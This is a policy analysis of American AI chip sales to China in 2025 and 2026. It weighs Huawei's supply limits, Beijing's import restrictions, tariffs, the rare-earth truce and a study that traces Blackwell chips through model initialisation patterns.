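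Two bottlenecks limit output. The first is yield, the share of chips on each silicon wafer that work. According to an Asia Society commentary that opposes the sales, the most advanced process at SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, reportedly has about a third of TSMC's yield and costs 40% to 50% more. At that yield, SMIC would have to process about three wafers to get as many working chips as TSMC gets from one. If the cost figure is per wafer, each working chip costs SMIC more than four times as much as it costs TSMC. These figures are only a rough guide to the cost of an Ascend, because they describe a 5-nanometre-class process, and McGuire believed in late 2025 that SMIC could not yet make AI chips on anything better than 7 nanometres.

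The second bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip. Washington restricted its export to China in December 2024. SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei could make 1.5 million dies in 2025, enough for 750,000 of its two-die 910C chips, but expected a memory shortage to limit it to 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips. As of November 2026, no Chinese company could make HBM in volume, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026). CXMT, the country's largest maker of ordinary working memory, had reportedly reached an early trial stage with one type of HBM. Huawei designs its own HBM but does not disclose who makes it. Chinese firms also buy foreign HBM on the grey market at higher prices, according to a Reuters source cited in CNews' *Китай в полтора раза поднял цены на чипы для ИИ* (2026).

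The memory shortage may not last. CXMT made a profit of 132 billion yuan (about $19.6 billion) in the first nine months of 2026, against a loss a year earlier, and is building more factories. But until it or another Chinese company masters HBM, Huawei can design a chip as fast as the H200 but cannot supply it in the quantities that Chinese companies want. American officials disagree about how close China is. Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, said in November 2026 that China might still be many years behind, according to World Journal's *貝森特：Nvidia晶片Ｈ200賣中國的政策不變*, whereas Lutnick was confident that the Chinese could build their own chips.

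### Whether imports replace Chinese chips or add to them

Every dollar that goes to Nvidia is "a dollar not spent on a Chinese rival like Huawei", Castro wrote in *Letting US Companies Sell Second-Tier Chips to China Is the Right Move* for the Center for Data Innovation, which is part of ITIF. This is true only if Huawei has a chip to sell instead.

Suppose Chinese companies want two million AI chips a year at current prices, Chinese factories can make 500,000, and Washington allows 850,000 imports of equal quality. Buyers take all 1.35 million, and the imports displace nothing. If the factories could make 1.8 million, total supply would be 2.65 million, 650,000 more than buyers want, and Chinese chipmakers would have to cut prices or production. Imports therefore displace more Chinese chips the more truth there is in the claim that China can make its own.

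In 2026 China looked much more like the first case. Chinese chipmakers raised their prices by 20% to 50% in two months that summer, according to CNews, and Huawei was asking more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) for its Ascend 950DT. DeepSeek alone planned to install at least 160,000 of these chips, nearly a third of all the 950-series chips in McGuire's middle assumption for the year. On the unofficial market, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan by the end of October, about three times the price a year earlier, according to a Reuters source in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Buyers would not have paid so much for old American chips if they could have bought enough Chinese ones.

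Castro denied in 2025 that there was a shortage, citing estimates that Chinese data centres were using only about 30% of their computing capacity. Some chips may well have been idle because they were in the wrong places or of the wrong kind, but Chinese developers were still turning customers away. After Zhipu released a new model in December 2025, it had to cap sign-ups for its coding product at 20% of the previous daily number, according to the Asia Society commentary. Castro's figure also weakens his case, since companies with that much spare capacity would have little reason to buy chips from Nvidia or Huawei.

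Huawei's market share does not show whether China can meet its own demand for AI chips. Eric Xu, a rotating chairman of Huawei, said in autumn 2026 that its Ascend chips now outsold Nvidia's in China. He gave no sales figures, and nobody has independently checked the claim, according to Kiến Thức's *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc*. In Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*, analysts expected Chinese products to take nearly the whole market. Both the claim and the forecast may be right, but when few imports enter the market, a Chinese company can win most of it and still leave most of the demand unmet.

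Imports could still hurt Huawei by lowering the price of the chips it does sell. If it sold 500,000 950DTs at 250,000 yuan each, it would take in 125 billion yuan, and a 20% price drop would cost it 25 billion yuan (about $3.7 billion) that it could otherwise spend on research. That loss would be serious for Huawei but small for the state, at about 7% of the 2024 investment fund. It would also have little effect on the memory bottleneck, because CXMT earns its profits from ordinary memory and already has plenty of money.

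If American chips pushed Huawei's out of Chinese data centres, Huawei could sell its own elsewhere. Xu said the company had no plans for large exports because it could not meet demand at home. The Asia Society commentary warns that American sales would free Huawei's scarce chips for export. That would weaken the case for the sales on Brookings' own terms, because Brookings worried most about Huawei winning data-centre customers outside the United States, where it already has many phone and network users.

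### Whether Nvidia's software keeps buyers dependent

CUDA is Nvidia's system for programming its chips. Most AI developers use it indirectly, through tools such as PyTorch, which call libraries that Nvidia's engineers have tuned for many years. When a developer moves a model to another company's chip, parts of it may run slowly or fail until engineers rewrite them. This dependence is what Lutnick meant by getting Chinese developers "addicted". A buyer with years of work in CUDA will pay more for an Nvidia chip than its speed alone would justify.

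There is good evidence that the tie still held in September 2026. The leading Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, were still training on Nvidia chips and using Chinese ones mostly for inference, according to Inc. Russia. But ServerNews' *Глава Huawei*, citing The Register, reports that Huawei's chip-design arm, HiSilicon, says the tie has weakened over the past 18 months. HiSilicon's explanation is that changes in AI model design have led developers to rely less on CUDA's special features. The company has a commercial interest in this claim because it wants to sell the alternative, but DeepSeek's conduct supports it to some extent. DeepSeek has worked with Huawei chips for more than a year and has released software tools that make them easier for other developers to use.

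Licensed H200 sales do little to keep Chinese developers dependent on CUDA. These developers also write for CUDA on Nvidia chips they bought before the restrictions, on chips they rent abroad or obtain from smugglers, and on weaker cards that need no licence, so few would have to give it up if H200 sales stopped.

This dependence also gives supporters of denial an argument. If moving to Huawei's chips takes years of engineering, refusing to sell hurts Chinese developers during those years, and the Asia Society commentary describes this friction as the purpose of the controls. Supporters of sales can reply that this works only once, because Chinese companies that have rewritten their software have less reason to return to American chips. Which side is right depends on whether the years of delay matter more than the years after them, and the software evidence cannot show that.

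### Beijing's limits on the H20 and H200

Limited sales can keep China dependent only if Beijing accepts that dependence, and it has mostly refused. The American ban on the H20 in April 2025 alarmed Chinese officials, who began pressing companies to switch to Chinese chips, according to ServerNews. When Washington allowed the H20 again that summer, Beijing kept it out. After Trump approved the H200, Beijing restricted that chip too, reportedly admitting limited numbers for training and steering companies towards Chinese chips for inference.

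If the CNAS average is right, the H200s waiting in Hong Kong in early November had more computing power than China would produce for itself in all of 2026. China had already largely refused delivery, Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told TechCrunch in an interview summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Nvidia's halt to shipments that month therefore changed little.

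The simplest reading is that Beijing saw the dependence Lutnick described and refused it, which defeats the argument. Xu gave the Chinese reasoning when he said that Huawei's chips are slower than imported ones but their supply is guaranteed, and that people in China do not accept a future in which outsiders decide which products they can have. If this reading is right, Beijing will keep its limits even when they are expensive, as it did in 2026 while the price of an H200 server tripled. If anything, Lutnick's public talk of addiction made that choice easier.

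Supporters of sales can read the same events as support for their theory. On this reading, Beijing would have no reason to block American chips unless it feared that they would take customers from Huawei and its Chinese competitors. The reported split between training and inference fits this reading well. Officials allowed the H200 for training, which Chinese chips do badly, and reserved inference, which Chinese chips can do, for domestic suppliers, as a government protecting an infant industry would.

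McGuire offered a third explanation in December 2025, when he called the refusal of the H20 "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to get better chips. This seemed right at first, because Washington had just offered the H200, but Beijing then restricted the H200 for most of a year. It may have been holding out for Blackwell chips, though that would have hurt its own companies, which were short of compute.

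The protectionist reading explains the details best, but it does not justify the policy. Beijing can admit American chips where they add to China's capabilities and exclude them where they would displace Chinese products, so the sales that go through tend to be the ones that do least to hold back Chinese chipmakers. Washington can tighten its own limits, but it cannot make Beijing accept chips for inference. The theory might have worked better if Washington had supplied chips steadily from the beginning, before the H20 ban showed Chinese officials how quickly the supply could stop.

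Chinese reactions in November 2026 suggest that China depends more on chips rented abroad than on H200s, which it was already turning away. When a new American rule on overseas data centres restricted those rentals, Martin Lau, the president of Tencent, said it "sets everyone back in China", as The Indian Express reported, and China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. Renting had been on course to supply nearly a third of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027, according to an Institute for Progress estimate in Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*. A threat to cut off rented chips would probably worry Beijing far more than a threat to stop H200 sales.

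Beijing nonetheless wants the option of buying, though it may still refuse to rely on the seller. Trump called the decision to reinstate Huang "correct and proper", according to Xinhua's *NVIDIA board reinstates Jensen Huang as president, CEO and board director* (2026). Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, told Bloomberg that Huang's return was a "huge victory" for the Chinese because it showed that Trump believed in technology exports to China.

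### Whether Nvidia needs the revenue

ITIF argues that the American market alone is too small to support globally competitive technology companies, which must sell worldwide to pay for each new generation of products. In 2025, Castro pointed to the $15 billion Nvidia expected to earn in China in the second half of that year. The H20 ban had just cost Nvidia about $5.5 billion.

Nvidia's later accounts make the claim hard to defend. Licensed sales to China made up about 2% of its $115.8 billion revenue in the quarter to 25 October 2026, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. Net profit was $65.3 billion, more than double that of a year earlier. Nvidia forecast revenue of $130 billion, give or take 3%, for the next quarter without those sales, according to Mathur's *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval* (2026). That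 3% margin, $3.9 billion, is larger than the $2.4 billion of Chinese sales that Nvidia gave up.

Sales to China would become important to Nvidia's revenue only at volumes that would remove much of the American lead in compute. Before the controls, China provided 20% to 25% of Nvidia's revenue, according to McGuire. To reach 20% today, with other sales unchanged, Nvidia would have to sell China about $28 billion worth of chips each quarter. That would be 5.7 million H200s a year at $20,000 each, nearly seven times what CNAS estimates the January 2026 rule would allow, or 2.8 million at $40,000 each, more than three times the limit. Sales at the legal ceiling would bring in $17 billion to $34 billion a year at those prices, or roughly 4% to 7% of Nvidia's current annual revenue.

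Nvidia also has more orders than it can fill. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the new rule on overseas data centres could cut the company's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year. Colette Kress, then the interim chief executive, replied that the rule would have no effect on total revenue because of the backlog of orders for Nvidia's newest chips, according to The Vanguard USA. If she is right, losing a Chinese customer costs Nvidia very little, because another buyer will take the chips.

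The argument would be stronger in a slump, and it may be stronger for AMD, which is smaller than Nvidia. If American orders dried up, factories would have spare capacity, and Chinese money could pay for research that Nvidia would otherwise cut. Nvidia's shares fell to their lowest price in a year on 20 November, during a wider sell-off in AI and chip companies, according to IBTimes Australia's *Bessent Says Jensen Huang Never Came Up in Trump's China Talks*. But Nvidia was not in such a slump in the autumn of 2026, when it was earning about $5 billion of profit a week.

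### Whether the chip on sale is far enough behind

Lutnick's remarks set two conditions for a chip sold to China. It must be well behind the best American chip but a step ahead of the best Chinese one, or nobody in China will want it. The H20 easily met the first condition but met the second only for running models. It had little to offer companies training models, where the tie to Nvidia's software is strongest.

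The H200, which is also suited to training, meets the second condition better and the first less well. According to IBTimes Australia, Bessent said on 20 November that it remained the most advanced chip Chinese companies could buy and that he expected no change, despite Nvidia's halt. The H200 is two generations behind Rubin, though a buyer can close much of that gap by using more chips.

Huang has argued that the ceiling would have to rise. "It's not like wood," he said of chip technology in Beijing in July 2025, adding that whatever Nvidia could sell in China should keep getting better. This follows from Lutnick's rule, because a fixed chip stays a step ahead only until Chinese designers catch up. Huawei's 960DT, due in early 2027, may pass the H200, and the Ascend 970, due in 2028, should read its memory three times as fast as the H200 does, according to ServerNews. Trump has suggested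 that Blackwell chips might go to China in two or three years. If both timetables hold, Huawei will have a faster chip for at least a year than any Washington allows Nvidia to sell for Chinese data centres. Nvidia could still attract buyers who want more chips than Huawei can make during that time, but those sales add most directly to China's compute.

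## The argument that selling access weakens the controls

If Washington has to raise its performance limit every few years to keep Chinese buyers interested, Beijing has good reason to treat each limit as temporary. Opponents of the sales worry about both the compute that each sale adds and what Beijing learns from it. They argue that by charging for access, Washington shows Beijing the price of a capability that a refusal would have put out of reach at any price. On this view, accepting payment makes a security control an ordinary trade matter, and both governments will then bargain over every later control.

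### The 15% share and the 25% tariff

President Trump told reporters in August 2025 that he had asked Jensen Huang for 20% of the revenue from H20 sales and accepted Huang's counteroffer of 15%, according to remarks reproduced in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD*. He defended the sales by calling the H20 "obsolete" and saying that Huawei already made something similar. He described the payment as the country's return for releasing Nvidia from a restriction. Nvidia sold roughly $50 million in H20s in the quarter to October 2025, and 15% of that is only $7.5 million.

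The arrangement had a weak legal basis. The US Constitution forbids taxes or duties on goods exported from any state, and the Export Control Reform Act forbids fees for considering licence applications. That August, Nvidia told investors that the government had published no regulation requiring the payment. The government could answer that Nvidia had agreed to pay, and that the constitutional ban may not cover chips that go from Taiwan to China without entering an American state. The first answer is weaker because Nvidia could not sell the chips without agreeing.

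The government gave the H200 charge a firmer legal basis by collecting it as a tariff when the chips enter the United States for their required testing. Other foreign customers can receive their chips directly from Asia and avoid the tariff. White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* (2026) describes the tariff as applying to chips "not intended for use in the United States". Importers can usually reclaim most of the duty on goods they re-export, but Trump's proclamation rules that out for these chips.

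Trump said the policy would support American jobs, strengthen manufacturing and benefit taxpayers, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. The Federal Register proclamation *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026) relies on section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president restrict imports that threaten national security. It argues that the United States fully manufactures only about 10% of the chips it needs, and that the tariff will encourage companies to make more of them in the country.

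The national security rationale fits the tariff's design badly. The proclamation exempts chips for American data centres, research, start-ups, repairs and most other domestic uses, so the tariff mostly falls on chips that leave the country again after testing. Washington requires these chips to be imported, then taxes them as part of a threat to national security. A court might treat that as an export tax. The government could respond that the duty does apply to imports, that courts have usually given presidents wide latitude under section 232, and that Nvidia could avoid the tariff by making China-bound chips in America. A lawsuit would also need a plaintiff, and Nvidia, the company with the most direct stake, lobbied for the sales.

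### Whether a price changes the control

If the H20 was as harmless as Trump said when he defended the deal, the control had no purpose and the 15% payment was a charge on ordinary trade. If the chip was dangerous, the payment did not reduce the danger, because a Chinese developer can do just as much with it whether or not the US Treasury received a share. The rate is also not proportional to the risk. It rose from 15% for the H20 to 25% for the H200, which has 6.7 times the total processing performance (TPP).

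Defenders can reply that security decisions are seldom all or nothing. Trump compared the chip sales to fighter jet sales, saying the United States sometimes sells jets abroad with 20% less capability than its own. The comparison supports selling a weaker product, but the United States sells its jets to partners, whereas the chip controls are meant to restrain China.

A charge can also work as mild denial by making compute more expensive. In the earlier comparison, servers made up 87 of the 145 that an H200 cluster cost. If Nvidia passed on the whole tariff, the cluster's cost would rise by at most 22. Chinese buyers on the unofficial market were already paying three times the previous year's price for H200 servers, so the increase would deter few of them.

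Tariff revenue from chip sales is too small to drive policy, though some critics fear that the government will come to want the money. If the tariff applied to the full sale price, the $2.4 billion of licensed sales in Nvidia's latest quarter would have yielded about $600 million. Sales at the legal ceiling would yield between $4 billion and $9 billion a year, less than 0.2% of federal revenue. The stronger objection concerns the example each sale sets.

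### Whether each sale sets the floor for the next

Trump allowed H20 sales to China in the summer of 2025, and that August he suggested selling a Blackwell chip with its performance cut by "30% to 50%". In November he decided against exporting such a chip, saying that only the United States would have the most advanced ones, according to the Institute for Progress. A month later he approved the H200. In November 2026 he told Fox News that Blackwells could go to China in "two years or three years", according to The Straits Times' *Trump suggests US can sell Blackwell chips to China in future*.

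Michael Horowitz of the Council on Foreign Relations had warned in the council's *The Consequences of Exporting Nvidia's H200 Chips to China* that Beijing might reject the H200, as it had the H20, and then demand Blackwell.

The formula in the January 2026 rule is a more specific precedent. It allows China half as many of a given chip as American customers have received. McGuire's *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China* applies the same formula to the GB300, a Blackwell chip, and finds that it could allow 2.5 million of them in 2027 and raise the compute that China installs that year by more than 1,000%. By TPP, those chips equal nearly nine million H200s, about ten times what the rule allows now. The rule excludes Blackwells because they exceed its performance limit, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could issue a new rule within days.

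Trump's timetable would not necessarily shrink the American lead. When he approved the H200, chips with its calculating speed had been available for about 38 months. The B300 came out in 2025, so a sale between late 2028 and late 2029 would come three to four years after its release. The permitted chips would improve, but the lag would stay steady. However, he said in the same interview that Blackwells would be obsolete "in another year". His term also ends in January 2029, so a successor would decide for most of the period he named.

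Officials have also refused or held back far more chips than they have approved. Companies asked to sell China 3,444,160 chips between December 2025 and May 2026, and BIS approved 879,868, or 26%, according to HeadTopics' *US-Exportgenehmigungen* (2026). BIS rejected requests from ByteDance and Alibaba for more than 1.1 million chips for data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. Alibaba sought about 950,000 chips and received approval for 75,000, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*.

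The evidence that each sale sets a floor is therefore one large step, from the H20 to the H200, and a remark about a possible next one. The H20 ban of April 2025 is evidence against it, because Washington withdrew a chip it had allowed for more than a year. McGuire's point about the formula is stronger, because an official who wants to permit Blackwells would already have a justification and a quantity limit.

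Congress could delay the next step, selling Blackwell chips to China. Senators Jim Banks and Elizabeth Warren want to bar those sales for at least 18 months, and have brought their AI Overwatch Act into the final negotiations over the annual defence bill, which usually passes in December. An 18-month bar starting at the end of 2026 would lapse in mid-2028, before the earliest date Trump named, so it would have an effect only if he changed his mind and allowed sales sooner.

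### Whether Beijing still believes American threats and promises

Washington has reversed itself several times since April 2025, and the Atlantic Council's *Why exporting advanced chips to China endangers US AI leadership* called the H200 approval the latest "pendulum swing". One reason is that officials can act quickly. They banned the H20 with "is-informed" letters, which tell a company directly that it needs a licence and bypass the normal rulemaking process, as Lennart Heim of the research organisation RAND explained to ChinaTalk.

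A rival gives in to a threat only if it expects the seller to keep up the punishment. Suppose a cut-off costs Beijing 100 a month and the concession Washington wants would cost it 600. If Beijing expects the cut-off to last two years, refusing would cost 2,400, so it should concede. If it expects Washington to relent after three months, refusing would cost only 300, so it should wait. The H20 ban lasted about three months. Zongyuan Zoe Liu, a China specialist at CFR, argues that Beijing has learned that Washington will back down under pressure or for convenience, which "reduces the leverage of future controls".

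Reversals that tighten controls make American promises less credible. Heim said in 2025 that the big Chinese cloud companies were buying Huawei chips as a hedge because they did not know when Washington would cut them off. China's Commerce Ministry said in November 2026 that the new American rule on overseas data centres violated understandings between Trump and Xi, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). Whether or not the rule did so, officials who believe it did will trust the next understanding less.

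But lifting a restriction does not always weaken later threats. Truman's threat to de Gaulle worked partly because American supplies could resume once French troops left. If Washington lifted the H20 ban because China had released its magnets, Beijing would have learned that concessions earn relief. But American officials explained the decision in several ways. Trump said the chip was obsolete, while Lutnick said the sales would get Chinese developers addicted to American technology and later linked the sales to magnets. Beijing therefore could not be sure what had changed their minds or what would work next time.

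Companies, at least, still take the controls seriously. BIS issued the overseas data-centre rule on 16 November 2026. Within ten days, Nvidia had reportedly suspended some sales to operators in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia until it knew how they could get licences, according to Investing News Network's *Nvidia Pauses Advanced Chip Orders in Southeast Asia* (2026). The companies expect Washington to enforce current rules, but Beijing's decisions depend on how long it expects those rules to last. Nobody outside the Chinese government can measure that expectation, so the credibility argument rests mainly on reasoning and officials' public statements.

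### Whether China's chips come at other buyers' expense

Nvidia said it was going ahead with making H200s for Chinese customers, according to *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank. Making these chips uses TSMC factory capacity and high-bandwidth memory, both of which are in short supply. This leaves less for other buyers, whereas selling old stock would have little effect on them.

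The 850,000 H200s that the rule would allow China carry about 120 million gigabytes of memory. If chipmakers could use that memory interchangeably, it would be enough for about 416,000 B300s, which is at least 8% of all the AI chips Nvidia made in 2025. Those B300s would have 1.7 times the combined TPP of the H200s. By this rough estimate, the sale would take more compute from other buyers than it gave China during a memory shortage.

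The January rule is meant to prevent this by requiring certification that sales will not delay American orders or divert factory capacity. The Bureau of Industry and Security requires supporting data, which it can check. These safeguards cover only customers who will use the chips in the United States, so a European or Japanese buyer could wait longer without anyone breaking the rule. The clause on diverted capacity names foundries but not memory makers, so only the clause on delays covers memory.

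McGuire doubts that an exporter could honestly sign such a certificate while memory is so scarce, or that officials could prove an exporter had knowingly signed a false one. He thinks strict enforcement would block most exports and loose enforcement would protect nobody. He was writing in January 2026, before any H200s had reached China under the rule, so he based his argument on the shortage and had no delayed orders to cite as evidence.

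The quantities sold so far, about 2% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, have been too small to delay many American orders. The 600,000 H200s reported in Hong Kong are a bigger concern, because they hold enough memory for nearly 300,000 B300s and were not helping China or anyone else. The argument would also lose its force in a slump, when factories would have spare capacity.

### Whether civilian sales reach the armed forces

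Exporters must certify that licensed chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons use. On 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released records of the license applications. According to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026), officials had approved sales to companies that the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies, and Nvidia had asked to work through "possible chip-smuggling fronts". *House Drops Nvidia AI Chip License Records* (2026), an article on the conservative news site RedState, reports that every application rated the risk of diversion as "low".

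Four buyers now on the Pentagon list received approval for 272,000 chips, 31% of the total. Tencent accounted for 150,000, and the Pentagon had listed it in January 2025, before the applications. The Pentagon added the other three, Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD, in February 2026, soon withdrew the listing, and restored it in June, after BIS had approved the sales. The list does not ban exports, and a company's presence on it does not prove that the Chinese army uses its chips, as HeadTopics notes.

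Nvidia's April 2026 application to sell 40,800 H200s to New Century Lettall Data Service in Hong Kong gives more reason for concern. RedState, citing findings by the New York Times and the research firm Strider Technologies, reports that the company's parent, Century Litong, runs a supercomputing centre in Shanghai that it leases from China's state aerospace and defence conglomerate. Century Litong's owner also holds 80% of a company whose parts, Strider found, go into Chinese missiles. These ownership and business ties do not show what the H200s would have been used for.

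The Chinese military's interest in American chips is easier to document. For *Silicon Twist* (2022), researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology examined thousands of the military's purchasing records and found that most of the chips it ordered were American designs. Those purchases predate the October 2022 controls. Horowitz wrote after the H200 decision that research shows the military is seeking Nvidia chips.

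No published evidence shows a licensed H200 in military hands, but it would be surprising to find any yet. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told the House committee in July 2026 that there had been very few deliveries, according to HeadTopics. The January rule also keeps licensed chips inside China, where American officials have little chance to check on them. McGuire points out that the most likely buyers are cloud companies with documented military or security ties. The army could rent time on their chips without taking possession of them. Even a small leak could matter, because one per cent of the approved chips is about 8,800, roughly the number needed to train a model of Kimi K3's size in 90 days.

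If the army needs only a few thousand chips, it can probably get them from the hundreds of thousands that smugglers have already brought in, even if licensed sales stop. The military argument against licensed sales is therefore strongest if the army needs more compute than smugglers can provide.

### Chips in exchange for rare earths

The strongest reply to all these objections is that a control can be worth more when Washington trades it away. A ban that Washington would never lift denies China chips but cannot win a concession, and in 2025 the United States badly needed one. China refines more than 90% of the world's rare earths and makes 99% of its low-purity gallium, and Chinese export controls that year helped press Washington to back down in the trade war, The Straits Times reports. If allowing some H20 sales to China again restored the supply of magnets for American cars and missiles,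 it may have been a good bargain.

By early December 2026, Beijing had suspended only some of its controls, and only for short periods. The table combines accounts from Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026), VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) and Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

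| Chinese control | Introduced | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on exports of dual-use goods (with civilian and military uses) to US military users | December 2024 | In force |
| Ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials for the United States | December 2024 | Suspended to 27 January 2027 |
| Licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium | April 2025 | In force |
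| Wider controls on five more rare earths, processing technology and some foreign products containing Chinese rare earths | October 2025 | Suspended to 10 January 2027 |

The tariff truce between the two countries also runs out on 10 January. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, told VOA that Beijing had extended a suspension but not dismantled its controls. Two-month extensions give Beijing regular occasions to reconsider, which keeps the threat alive with little downside.

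The table weakens the claim that Washington got a good deal. The truce left in place the restrictions that matter most to US defence, including the controls on dysprosium and terbium, which are used in missile magnets, and the ban on sales to the American military. Beijing had also announced the October 2025 controls only weeks before it agreed to suspend them, much as Washington had briefly banned the H20 before selling permission to export it.

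The H200 may not have been part of any exchange. Trump and Xi agreed on the truce in late October 2025, and China suspended its controls in November, before Trump approved the H200 in December. Horowitz called the approval a "unilateral concession". Washington may have hoped the approval would keep the truce going, but that would mean trading chips for goodwill. Washington can't take back chips that have reached China, which keep working for years, while Beijing can let its suspension lapse in January.

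Chips and critical minerals also give their sellers different amounts of leverage. Manufacturers use up rare earths and gallium, so a cut-off hurts as soon as their stocks run out. Washington's closest equivalent is its threat to cut off the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, which the November rule put into effect.

Beijing's response suggests it also fears a break. Its Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures over the rule but on 24 November extended the suspension of the gallium and germanium ban. The next day Washington announced plans for a 20% tariff on Chinese goods, and the ministry said it reserved the right to take "necessary measures". Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, said Beijing should hold off on reimposing rare-earth controls because reimposing them would destroy the truce, according to a syndicated report carried by NDTV. China would then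 lose its tariff relief and invite more chip controls.

Each government can therefore hurt the other, and each has so far avoided using its strongest measure in full. In the short run the minerals give China the advantage, because American manufacturers cannot replace them quickly. But every time China uses that power, it gives other countries a reason to build their own mines and refineries, just as American controls gave China a reason to build chip factories. Selling the chips can be a good use of American leverage if Washington gets something lasting in return and says what it is. The public record of the H20 and H200 decisions does not show that it did either.

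### What the sales ask of allies

The controls on chipmaking machines depend on the Netherlands and Japan, which both restricted exports of advanced machines in 2023, at a cost to their own companies. If Washington allows chip sales to China and takes a 25% cut, the Dutch and Japanese governments may wonder why their companies should keep losing sales for the sake of security. Washington can coherently answer that machines let China make its own chips for years, while a chip sale is limited in quantity. That answer is harder to give while the president describes the sales as a benefit to American taxpayers.

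There is little evidence of how either government has reacted. The clearest response from East Asia in late 2026 came after the United States tightened its rules, when South Korean and Taiwanese chipmakers suspended some shipments to Chinese customers, according to BOL News' *China extends key mineral export relief in U.S. trade dispute*. Their compliance with stricter rules does not show how allies would respond to looser ones.

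Japan has a further grievance because it also faces Chinese restrictions on rare earths. When Beijing extended its pause for the United States in November, it was unclear whether Japan would get similar relief. If Washington uses chip sales to secure minerals for itself while Japan goes without, Tokyo will have less reason to keep bearing the cost of restricting its own machine exports.

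## What Chinese developers have trained, and on which chips

The best-known strong model trained on performance-limited chips is DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. DeepSeek trained it on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips. In its technical report, the company reported that training took 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 57 days on all the chips, which would cost $5.6 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour.

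The $5.6 million figure covers only the final training run, though many people took it for the cost of the model. DeepSeek left out earlier research and trial runs, and the figure is a rental price, so it also excludes salaries. Cunningham puts the final run at no more than a fifth of the whole programme's compute. At that share, the programme used about 14 million chip-hours, worth $28 million at the same rental rate.

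DeepSeek-V3 is good evidence that skilled engineers can overcome slow links between chips, but weak evidence about a slower chip like the H20, because it was trained on H800s, which calculate as fast as the H100. The run was also small by 2026 standards. Cunningham estimates that training Kimi K3 took about seven times as many calculations, which would take the DeepSeek-V3 cluster nearly 14 months instead of 57 days.

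Moonshot AI disclosed that it had used H800s for Kimi K2 (July 2025) and Kimi K2.5 (January 2026), so Chinese developers were still building competitive models on these chips more than two years after Washington ended their sale.

### How a model's parameters identify a chip

American officials and journalists had alleged for some time that Chinese developers were also using Blackwell chips, which they cannot buy without a licence. Unemployment Labs published the first technical evidence on 12 November 2026, in the study that supplied the earlier estimate for Kimi K3. Will DePue, who led the study, used only the models' published parameters.

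Before training begins, a developer gives every parameter a starting value that looks random. A generator computes these values from a single number, the seed, and the same seed always produces the same values. An AI chip fills in billions of them quickly by dividing the job among parallel workers called threads. Each thread has its own list of numbers, and the threads take turns placing them in the model.

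With three threads, whose lists are A, B and C, the first six values in the model are A1, B1, C1, A2, B2 and C2. With four threads and the same seed and lists, they are A1, B1, C1, D1, A2 and B2, so the order differs from the fourth value onwards. The order therefore depends on the number of threads, which depends on how many processor cores the chip has. Owen (2026) explains in *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means* that each core runs 2,048 threads in a large job.

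| Chips | Cores | Threads |
|---|---|---|
| H100, H200 and H800 (Hopper) | 132 | 270,336 |
| B200 and B300 (Blackwell) | 148 | 303,104 |
| GB200 and GB300 (Blackwell) | 152 | 311,296 |

Training changes most parameters, but some hardly move, such as those reserved for words that never appeared in the training text. Others keep a faint statistical relation to their starting values. DePue tried about six trillion combinations of seed and thread layout and picked the one that best reproduced these traces of the starting values. He then tested that combination, unchanged, on parameters he had kept out of the search.

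Trying six trillion combinations will produce some accidental matches. DePue calculated that the best of these should be about 8 standard deviations above ordinary random variation. For the six models that matched Blackwell, the strongest evidence was between 49 and 1,385 standard deviations above it, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

He also checked the method against 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and it matched the disclosure every time. A method that fails one time in ten could still get all 24 right. The strength of the check also depends on how many of those models were trained on Blackwell chips, since people dispute the Blackwell readings. At least one was, Nvidia's own Nemotron-3 Ultra, and the method gave the same reading for it as for Kimi K3.

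The tests on real chips are more convincing. On a B300, DePue regenerated 461 of 469 selected rows of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's starting values almost exactly, and 445 of them matched in every bit. An H100 could not reproduce them. On a GB200, he regenerated all 13 rows of starting values that remained in Kimi K3.

### The six models

The models that matched Blackwell came from four developers, all of which had earlier models that matched Hopper. The last column gives DePue's best estimate of the number of Blackwell chips in the final training run, with his full range in brackets.

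| Developer | Last Hopper match | Blackwell match | Estimated chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | V4-Flash, April 2026 | 1,000–1,500 (250–4,500) |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | V4-Pro, April 2026 | 2,000–2,500 (750–6,000) |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 2,000–3,000 (1,000–8,000) |
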